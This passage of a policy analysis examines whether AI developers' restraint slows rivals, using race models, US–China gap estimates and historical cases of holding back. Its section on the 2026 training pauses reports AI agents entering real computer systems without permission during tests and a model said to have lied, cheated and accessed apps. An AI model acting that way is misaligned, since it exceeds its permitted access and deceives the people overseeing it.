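With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example at 0.9, in which the leader starts exactly at the safe level and slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader races, its future profits are worth 0.345 on their scale. If it slows down and the rival keeps racing after catching up, they are worth 0.340. If the rival also paces once it has caught up, the same formulas give 0.370. Slowing down therefore loses the leader 0.005 if the rival keeps racing and gains it 0.025 if the rival paces, so the leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely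 to pace.

The same paper shows why hidden progress is a problem. Suppose companies see their rivals' models only on release, six months after the models are built. If working safely means advancing at half of top speed, a company that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. A longer delay makes secret racing more tempting. Embedded evaluators who reported on unreleased models would shorten the delay.

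Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because companies can also use information to reward a rival for slowing down and to punish one for speeding up. Information increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams could use it only to decide how much risk to take.

### How much one developer's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three equally advanced developers to quantify how rivals respond when one slows down. Each developer decides what share of its compute to spend on capability research, starting from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Faster research improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three would ruin them all. Gan set the model's parameters so that, when all three race, they spend 50% of their compute on research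 and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

One developer then holds back, either alone or because a rule binds all three:

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's share if it acts alone | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if a rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
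| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one developer slows down, its rivals also slow down a little in every case, and the risk falls, so these results don't support the idea that restraint backfires. But a developer acting alone achieves only 27–30% of what the same restraint would achieve as a common rule. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

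When one of *N* developers slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer would keep without winning. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, it has to be more than 3 times as large, and with four, more than 8 times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up, because the slowdown brings their odds of winning closer to even, and extra speed improves a developer's odds most when they are about even.

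Gan found that developers also respond to safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would race faster because racing would be less dangerous, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

Risk also rises with the number of developers. In Gan's model, it is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts them from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, companies race even though they expect a net loss from winning. In both models, having one fewer company would make the race safer. But the paper adds that the entry of a cautious public developer can sometimes help, which gives some support to people who think a careful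 competitor improves the race.

### A worked example with unequal developers

Most of these models treat developers as equally careful by nature, but the displacement claim depends on some being more careful than others. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Two developers are trying to build the same dangerous system. Each has a success rate of 0.25 a year, so either alone would take four years on average. The risk of disaster is 10% if the careful one succeeds first and 30% if its rival does. As in Loury's model, the rates add up to 0.5 a year, so the system arrives after two years on average. Each developer is equally likely to be first, so the average risk is 20%.

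If the careful developer leaves, the risk rises to 30%. To make up for this, the rival's risk has to fall by a third, back to 20%, in whatever extra time the departure creates. How much time that is depends on the rival's response:

| | Average arrival | Extra time | Yearly fall in the rival's risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers stay | 2 years | | |
| Careful one leaves, rival's rate doubles | 2 years | None | Can't break even |
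| Careful one leaves, rival's rate stays the same | 4 years | 2 years | 18% |
| Careful one leaves, rival's rate halves | 8 years | 6 years | 6.5% |

This calculation overstates the case for leaving because it treats the average dates as certain. The rival might succeed in the first few months, before anyone has learned much. Suppose instead that both developers' risks fall steadily from the start at a rate *δ*, and that the remaining rival's success rate is *k*. The average risk is then 0.2 × 0.5/(0.5 + *δ*) if the careful developer stays and 0.3 × *k*/(*k* + *δ*) if it leaves. To break even by leaving, the risk has to fall by 39% a year if the rival's rate is unchanged, or by about 10% a year if the rate is halved.

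Both patent-race models suggest that, at least with an interest rate of around 5%, a single remaining rival would slow down because it has nobody left to beat. With several rivals left, Loury's model suggests they would speed up instead.

The result also depends on how much more careful the departing developer was. If the rival's risk were 12% instead of 30%, the average risk with both in the race would be 11%. The rival's risk would then have to fall by only a twelfth, which even a short delay might achieve.

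### What the models leave out

Most of these models leave out the fact that companies learn from each other. A follower can study a leader's products, hire its staff or train on the output of its AI models. If the leader stops, the follower loses that help and may slow down without wanting to. Gan considers the extreme case where every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace a common rule would set. But real companies keep secrets, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

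Investors and employees can also move to a rival. In the worked example, if all the careful developer's money, chips and staff went to its rival, the rival's rate might double, and leaving would only do harm. But if investors saw the departure as a warning about the whole industry, the rival might struggle to raise money and slow down.

Governments hardly appear in this debate, except as the source of a rule that binds every developer. A developer that stopped might persuade a government to restrain the others, which would be worth much more than its own delay. But it might equally lose the influence it had as a leading company.

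The patent races and the Armstrong model end with a single success, but real AI capabilities arrive gradually, and each new model gives rivals and governments a chance to notice problems and change course. Fudenberg and Koh and Gan let capability grow over time but fix the amount of safety research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation and suggests letting each side choose how much to invest in safety. The limitation matters a great deal for a company like Anthropic, whose departure could reduce safety research as well as slow the race.

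## How large the American lead over China is and what China would do with a slowdown

People who argue against an American slowdown in AI nearly always cite China as the rival. Applied to countries, the structural claim is that China will reach each capability at about the same time whatever American companies do, and the displacement claim is that China will take the lead if they hold back. Both claims depend on how far behind China is and how much of its progress comes from following the Americans.

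### How many months behind

Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data through about the end of 2025, American companies had built every frontier model since 2023, and the best Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, got a similar figure using a different method. In April 2026 it evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) assumed that each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*)). It estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

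On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds were about 12 times as high. V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind, level with models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests:

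| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (public mathematics problems) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software engineering, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 Pro keeps up on the public tests but falls well behind on the two non-public ones. Its developers may have tuned it for the tests they could see, or the non-public tests may measure things it is worse at. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more trustworthy than DeepSeek's. Choosing different tests, or weighting them differently, would change the estimated gap in months.

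Stanford's AI Index gives the gap as a percentage. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the 2026 edition for a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' top models. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of around 3%. Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast scores rise, and on some scales a percentage means very little. For example, V4 Pro is 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, but adding 10,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 4% without any change in the models.

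The estimates diverged most in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. A typical headline was Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But Kimi K3's performance was very uneven. The Decoder reported that it beat every other tested model at building web interfaces in human preference ratings, but got only about 39% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, where some American models scored close to 90%. *On Kimi K3* pointed out that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so the model is weak evidence that the trend had changed.

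Other estimates from 2026 are similar. A Center for a New American Security report, presented in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), puts the lead at 3–12 months. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Open-weight models and Chinese models are not the same group, but they overlap a lot. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the gap at up to nine months. Four to nine months seems a fair range for general ability, but the estimates are too rough to support a more precise figure.

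### From o1 to R1

One episode shows how quickly a follower can move and how imprecise "months behind" is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The full o1 followed on 17 December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download.

R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, between o1-mini's 136.6 and o1's 142.7. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to turn such scores into a gap, and they give three different answers here:

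- Compared with o1-mini, the nearest weaker model, R1 was more than four months behind.
- Compared with o1, the nearest stronger one, it was 34 days behind.
- Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models. A line rising at that rate from o1-mini reaches R1's score about two months before R1 came out.

The third method is probably the best because it depends least on when companies release their models. Even so, the margin of error on R1's score spans about four points, or nearly four months of progress.

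DeepSeek also seems to have used much less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and, very speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. Several other developers produced reasoning models within months of o1, although OpenAI had published little about how it worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners put in the effort to break once one had shown it was possible.

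If OpenAI had kept o1 to itself, R1 might have come much later, assuming DeepSeek learned from o1 which of many ideas was worth its scarce chips. If DeepSeek was already most of the way there, secrecy would have changed very little. The dates fit both explanations, but they do show that a leader who releases a breakthrough can't count on staying ahead for a year.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which one company leaps ahead and the others then work out what it did and catch up. A measurement in autumn 2024 would have come at the start of such a cycle, and one in January 2025 at the end.

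### What a follower gets from the leader

For anyone considering a slowdown, the current gap matters less than how the gap would change, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide China's AI capabilities into two parts. One is home-grown and comes from Chinese chips, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, training on American models' outputs, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models as research assistants.

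Ideas spread even when companies try to keep them secret, because researchers gossip, change jobs and reverse-engineer what they can see. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenth of the compute. A follower that instantly understood a new method would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Ideas also spread from China to the United States, especially through the open-weight models that Chinese companies release and American companies can study.

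Training on a rival's outputs, loosely called distillation, helps the follower more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to transfer much of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 into another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 94% on a standard mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on that test but only 29% on a harder one, where R1 scored 80%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, but not ten times less.

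Cutting China off from the outputs of American models might achieve less than this suggests. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a blogger at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers now use distillation, which is training on another model's outputs, mainly to get a model started. The big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Chinese companies have to do that themselves. They could also pay Chinese experts to write the starting data, and probably prefer distillation because it is cheaper and easier than managing people.

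Theft could matter more than all other factors combined, because a company that steals a model's weights gets the finished model and immediately erases the lead.

### What slowing the leader would do to the gap

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that China's dependence on American models is a reason for the United States to slow down. If it did, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal, so they would slow down too.

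A simple model gives a sense of how much difference this could make. Suppose China is eight months behind and the gap is steady, so both countries advance at the same speed. A fraction *h* of China's speed is home-grown. The rest comes from following, and it shrinks in proportion to the gap, because a closer follower has less left to copy. American companies then slow to a fraction *s* of full speed. If *s* is greater than *h*, China never catches up, and the gap settles at 8 × (*s* − *h*)/(1 − *h*) months of full-speed progress. Otherwise it catches up after the following number of months:

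| American speed | China's speed doesn't change | 90% home-grown | 60% home-grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 55 | Never |
| 50% | 16 | 18 | 32 |
| Complete stop | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Amodei's rule, that a leader can slow down only by the length of its lead, describes the first column. In the last column, American companies could run at half speed for 32 months and finish 16 months behind their original schedule, twice their lead. A complete stop would gain them only 10 months. A gentle slowdown gains more time in this model because China spends longer close behind the leader, where it has little to copy.

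All this depends on *h*, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that China has already absorbed what it can from the AI models Americans have released. If it hasn't, a slowdown gives it time to work through the backlog at its old speed. The effect disappears if American companies slow their training but more of what they know reaches China, for example because they publish more or someone steals a powerful unreleased model.

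### Nine times the compute

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, makes the most detailed case that America can slow down without too much risk. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers only national security. The slowdown would apply only to research, perhaps through a cap on research compute, and companies would keep putting AI to use. Parrack estimates that America leads China by several years in compute but only a few months in research.

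Parrack also suspects that a steadier pace would slow progress only a little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A slowdown would also give American companies time to protect their models from spies, and they can't rely on any lead until those models are protected.

The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, though other estimates are mostly a little lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave America 77% of capacity and China 12%, or 6.4 to 1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or roughly 7 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at 10 to 1. Counts by location can miss chips that Chinese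 companies rent abroad. If those chips amounted to another 5% of the world's compute, Bogaart and colleagues' ratio would fall below 5 to 1, which would still be a large American advantage.

Companies do research, though, and Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. The ratio depends on which companies one compares. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

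Parrack then estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable AI. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't run everything in parallel. The two figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, which is a plausible assumption rather than a measurement. If speed grew with the 0.3 power instead, the same advantage would make research only about 1.5 times as fast. Either exponent is consistent with Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of whether compute can replace researchers.

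If Parrack is right, an American company could match its counterpart's research with 29% of its own compute. Or it could use twice as much compute on research as its counterpart, advance about 1.4 times as fast, and still have 43% of its compute left for safety and security. But companies that research 1.9 times as fast should be pulling away, and the measured gap has stayed fairly steady for years. One explanation is that the advantage is new, since it comes partly from using AI to do research. Another is that China gets nearly half its speed from following, which would put it near the last column of the table above.

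### If China pools its chips, or gets more of them

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail, one of which is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies remain divided. Parrack writes that if China put half its compute into research, each American frontier company could match it with a small fraction of its own, leaving America about 17 times as much compute for everything else.

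If China has 1 unit of compute, America has 9, and each uses half a unit for research, they have 0.5 and 8.5 left, which gives the ratio of 17. This assumes that only one American company matches China's research. If four did, the ratio would be 14. The claim that a company could match China with a "small fraction" of its compute is harder to reconcile with its 3.5-fold advantage over its Chinese counterpart. For half of China's compute to equal a quarter of the American company's, that company would need 2 units, so its counterpart would already have 57% of China's compute. If the counterpart had 20%, the American company would need 71% of its own compute to keep up with a pooled Chinese project. Chinese pooling is therefore a serious danger for a single American company, but much less serious for the country, provided that American companies can pool their compute too or the government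 can make them.

Parrack's second worry is that export controls might fail during a slowdown. Smugglers already get around them. Trade data suggest that $3 billion of chips were smuggled to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is only about a third of what Anthropic alone now spends on compute in a quarter. Making chips domestically is also slow. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project describes China's main chipmaker, SMIC, as far behind the cutting edge and expects China still to need some smuggling in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about what comes after.

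American policy may be the weakest point. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, though Rhodium thinks something in between is more likely. If so, a slowdown lasting many years would be risky, because the compute advantage it relies on might not last as long. A slowdown of a year or two would fit within the period when China will probably still be short of chips.

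The third worry is that America might lose its lead by accident. Parrack's figures suggest that it could recover. An American company that was three months behind and researching 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months. Even if the two countries' models stayed equally good, America could run about nine times as many AI workers. But the 1.9 figure assumes that both countries have equally capable AI, and if China had pulled ahead, it would have better AI to do its research. America would also have to notice that it had fallen behind, and nobody outside a Chinese company can easily test a model it hasn't released. For both reasons, it seems wise to keep some of the lead.

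### What China is trying to do

There is real evidence that China is racing to develop AI. Contrary Research notes that Beijing has treated AI as a national strategic priority since 2017, and government money and directives have followed. Epoch AI sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that China is moving towards a bigger push for human-level AI. Chinese companies release strong models quickly, and smugglers are going to great trouble to bring chips into the country.

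The goal of the race is less clear. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of race rhetoric, argued that the rhetoric had come to exaggerate the reality. China's declared aims are mostly about using AI. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to the Chinese editors quoted on Huxiu, China described AI that would serve every industry and help poorer countries close the digital divide. Governments present their aims favorably at conferences, but the editors also write with some satisfaction that cheap Chinese AI, along with 5G networks and solar power, is breaking an American monopoly. This is competition for customers and influence, which a country can win without being first to superintelligence.

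Chinese developers sound doubtful that they will soon take the lead. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that the gap with America might be widening. The head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years at 20% or less, according to TheWhiteBox. They may be playing down their chances, since a company that wants government help with chips benefits from seeming to need it.

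For the displacement claim, though, China's intentions may matter less than how far its companies are behind the leader. A company that only wants to sell cheap AI to factories will still build a dangerous system if it copies the frontier closely enough. If the leader stops, that company reaches the same point a few months later, even if nobody in Beijing has decided to race. Going further requires new ideas and a lot of compute, and whether China's government wants to be first matters a great deal at that stage.

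### How China reacted to the calls to slow down

Chinese commentators took the September proposals as a trick. The experts Qi cites think that American companies that want to slow down and American officials who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that people who find it hard to stay ahead want everybody else to slow down, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming edge. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, was more diplomatic, calling for open and inclusive AI development and warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

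Qi chose these experts for a state newspaper, and two of the three study trade, so they can't tell us what China's AI researchers or leaders privately think about the risks. But a Chinese official could reasonably read Amodei's essay as a request that China stay behind, because the same plan that asked America to slow down also asked it to tighten chip controls and stop distillation. Ma's prediction was already doubtful, since OpenAI had paused training in July, and Anthropic put off a training run in November. Slowdowns that outsiders can check are probably the best answer to this kind of suspicion.

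### Whether a lead makes a deal easier

In mid-September, Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) previewed a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, with AI at the top of the agenda because of worries about catastrophic risk. An agreement on the pace of frontier AI development still seemed some way off on 1 December, when tilmanr and Schaeffer were planning for the possibility of no deal with China at all. The two governments have a dialogue on AI, and IFP, an American think tank, wants them to use it to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.

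Anthropic argues that talks about safety are most likely to succeed if America first secures its lead with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Bauschard sees a danger in this, because an overwhelming American lead could make China think it has little time left to act. He cites a report warning that Beijing might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

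Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China won't accept any deal that keeps it in second place permanently. An equal slowdown would do that by freezing the gap. Salib therefore wants the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. That seems more promising than asking China to trust American motives, but the threat works as leverage only if America will give something up in return. The obvious offer is to loosen chip controls, but each chip that America lets through reduces the compute advantage that, on Parrack's argument, allows it to slow down.

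## What happened when researchers and developers held back

Game theory and estimates of China's lead suggest what rivals might do when somebody holds back. In a few cases somebody did hold back, and we know roughly what the rivals did next and how soon. The time gained is always partly a guess, because we can't observe what would have happened without the restraint.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

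In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, was working in New York. He realized that if each split atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, and somebody might build a bomb. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was looking for the neutrons, and raised the idea of keeping such results out of the journals so that Germany wouldn't learn of them.

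The historian Spencer Weart describes what followed in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). Joliot didn't take up the idea, and in March his team published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing in separate experiments at Columbia University and were holding back their papers. Szilard's friends cabled Paris to appeal again, and British physicists expected their own journals to cooperate. In early April Joliot refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late because a news service had already told the American press about similar work in Washington. His team also believed in open science and wanted to be first. The Columbia physicists then published too.

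A single refusal ended the agreement. On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Two German physicists wrote to their government about the uses of uranium that same day, and another two did so two days later. One of the pairs told the army that the first country to exploit uranium would have an unsurpassable advantage.

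Secrecy would probably have gained only a few months, because Germans had discovered fission and three teams had found, within weeks of each other, that it releases neutrons. But Germany already had a uranium project taking shape when it went to war in September 1939, so even a few months might have been useful.

Szilard did better in 1940, when he had to persuade only his own colleagues. The reactor they had in mind needed a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. That spring Fermi measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found that it would make a good moderator. Szilard asked him not to publish the result. Richard Rhodes writes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that Fermi was furious, but gave way when a senior colleague, George Pegram, also asked for secrecy.

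In January 1941 Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg and got the wrong answer, probably because his graphite contained impurities. The German project relied on heavy water instead of graphite. Nearly all of it came from one plant in Norway, and Allied saboteurs and bombers wrecked the supply. The Germans never achieved a chain reaction, which the Americans had started in graphite in December 1942.

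If Fermi had published his graphite measurement, Bothe would have had a reason to check his own. On this reading, withholding it helped keep Germany from using graphite for the rest of the war, though only because Bothe's measurement was wrong. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered. Mark Walker has argued that German army officials knew impurities might explain Bothe's result, and chose heavy water because very pure graphite looked too expensive. By early 1942 the army had also concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Even if publication had led to a working German reactor, Germany would still have lacked anything like the American industrial effort.

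Other secrets didn't last as well. In 1940 the American physicist Louis Turner held back a paper in which he suggested that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for bombs. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had a similar idea in Berlin that summer, and Fritz Houtermans developed it further in 1941. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and he urged Stalin to start a project too.

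Szilard was helping to build the bomb and wanted Germany to stay behind; he did not intend to slow the American work. His case is therefore evidence about keeping knowledge from competitors who are behind, and much weaker evidence about whether a scientist can slow the leaders.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth its size. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

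Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released a copy on 22 August. They estimated that anyone could train one with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would release his own version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, but about six months later others released a replication that had cost about $50,000 in computing. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is only weak evidence that the caution was mistaken, because OpenAI couldn't have known this in February and the delay itself may have prevented some misuse. The delay didn't slow capability research, and in May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

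Leahy's change of mind is more encouraging. He had no obligation to OpenAI, and he held back because its researchers and others gave him reasons to. Staged release also continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first. Both companies might have adopted this practice without the example of GPT-2, since it is an obvious precaution for a model that can break into computers.

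### The first Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 and kept it for research, partly because it feared setting off a commercial race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic didn't offer Claude to the public until March 2023.

Of these cases, this one looks most like displacement. The gap lasted a few months, and the company that filled it changed the industry. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Google had built similar chatbots but kept them from the public, partly out of concern for its reputation. In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January, Microsoft agreed to invest more in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. Stanford's AI Index later found that private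 investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while total private investment in AI fell.

Anthropic's restraint wasn't necessarily a mistake. If it had released Claude that summer, the same boom might have started a few months earlier with Anthropic leading it. If so, by holding back Anthropic gave the world a few more months before the boom and gave up a chance to be the best-known AI company. Amodei later told Time that he suspected the decision had been right, but that it wasn't clear-cut.

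Anthropic's loss of position wasn't permanent. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company completed the largest initial public offering on record in November 2026. People who argue that a careful developer can't risk falling behind need to explain why Anthropic recovered so well. One explanation is that it only delayed a product and kept training models throughout.

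The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If that is right, they had heard about the model but not about Anthropic's decision to hold it back. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can safely stop only if its rival sees it stop, and Anthropic had not made its decision public.

### The training pauses of August 2026

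During the summer of 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into real computer systems without permission during tests. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, the document's date. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking abilities.

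OpenAI wrote that the pause came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, while many other jobs waited. Giving safety work this head start was a small-scale form of differential technological development, within one company and for a few weeks.

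Anthropic initially said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, Axios reported. About two weeks later, the company disclosed that it, too, had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two companies competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

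OpenAI's closest rival doesn't seem to have used the pause to race ahead. Each company may have slowed because the other did, which would make their efforts strategic complements. But each also had incidents of its own to deal with, which would explain both pauses even if neither company had been watching the other. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested that the employees' July statement deserved some of the credit. That is also possible, and the three explanations are hard to separate.

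The product delay was short. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the new measures were probably enough for the current generation of agents if OpenAI implemented them well, but he was less sure about the next generation. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* also quotes Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who said that "pacing buys time, not safety" and that nobody can improvise a good pacing strategy during a crisis.

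### A resignation in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

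Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* notes that Coxon had worked on training models at both companies, so his departure did reduce the labour going into frontier capability work. There is no sign that it slowed progress. METR reported in November that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate is too rough to detect the loss of one person, but a large effect seems very unlikely.

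Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. About an hour later, Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed by lunchtime and Demis Hassabis by the evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. All this took nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

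Meanwhile, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session and do something about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Several of these developments were under way before Coxon resigned, so he can't be credited with all of them, although ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) places the company heads' agreement after his resignation. About a week before he resigned, Anthropic had said it would soon explain how it meant to help with pacing, so Amodei was probably going to write something anyway. Axios had covered Sanders's push for a pause on 3 September. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and Berkowitz suspects that the companies also wanted to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

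The public alarm that week probably helps explain Musk's sudden endorsement. Coxon probably got more people to listen and made it more awkward for company heads to say nothing. The practical result was modest. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators, but President Trump pushed back against a slowdown, and nothing similar was happening in China.

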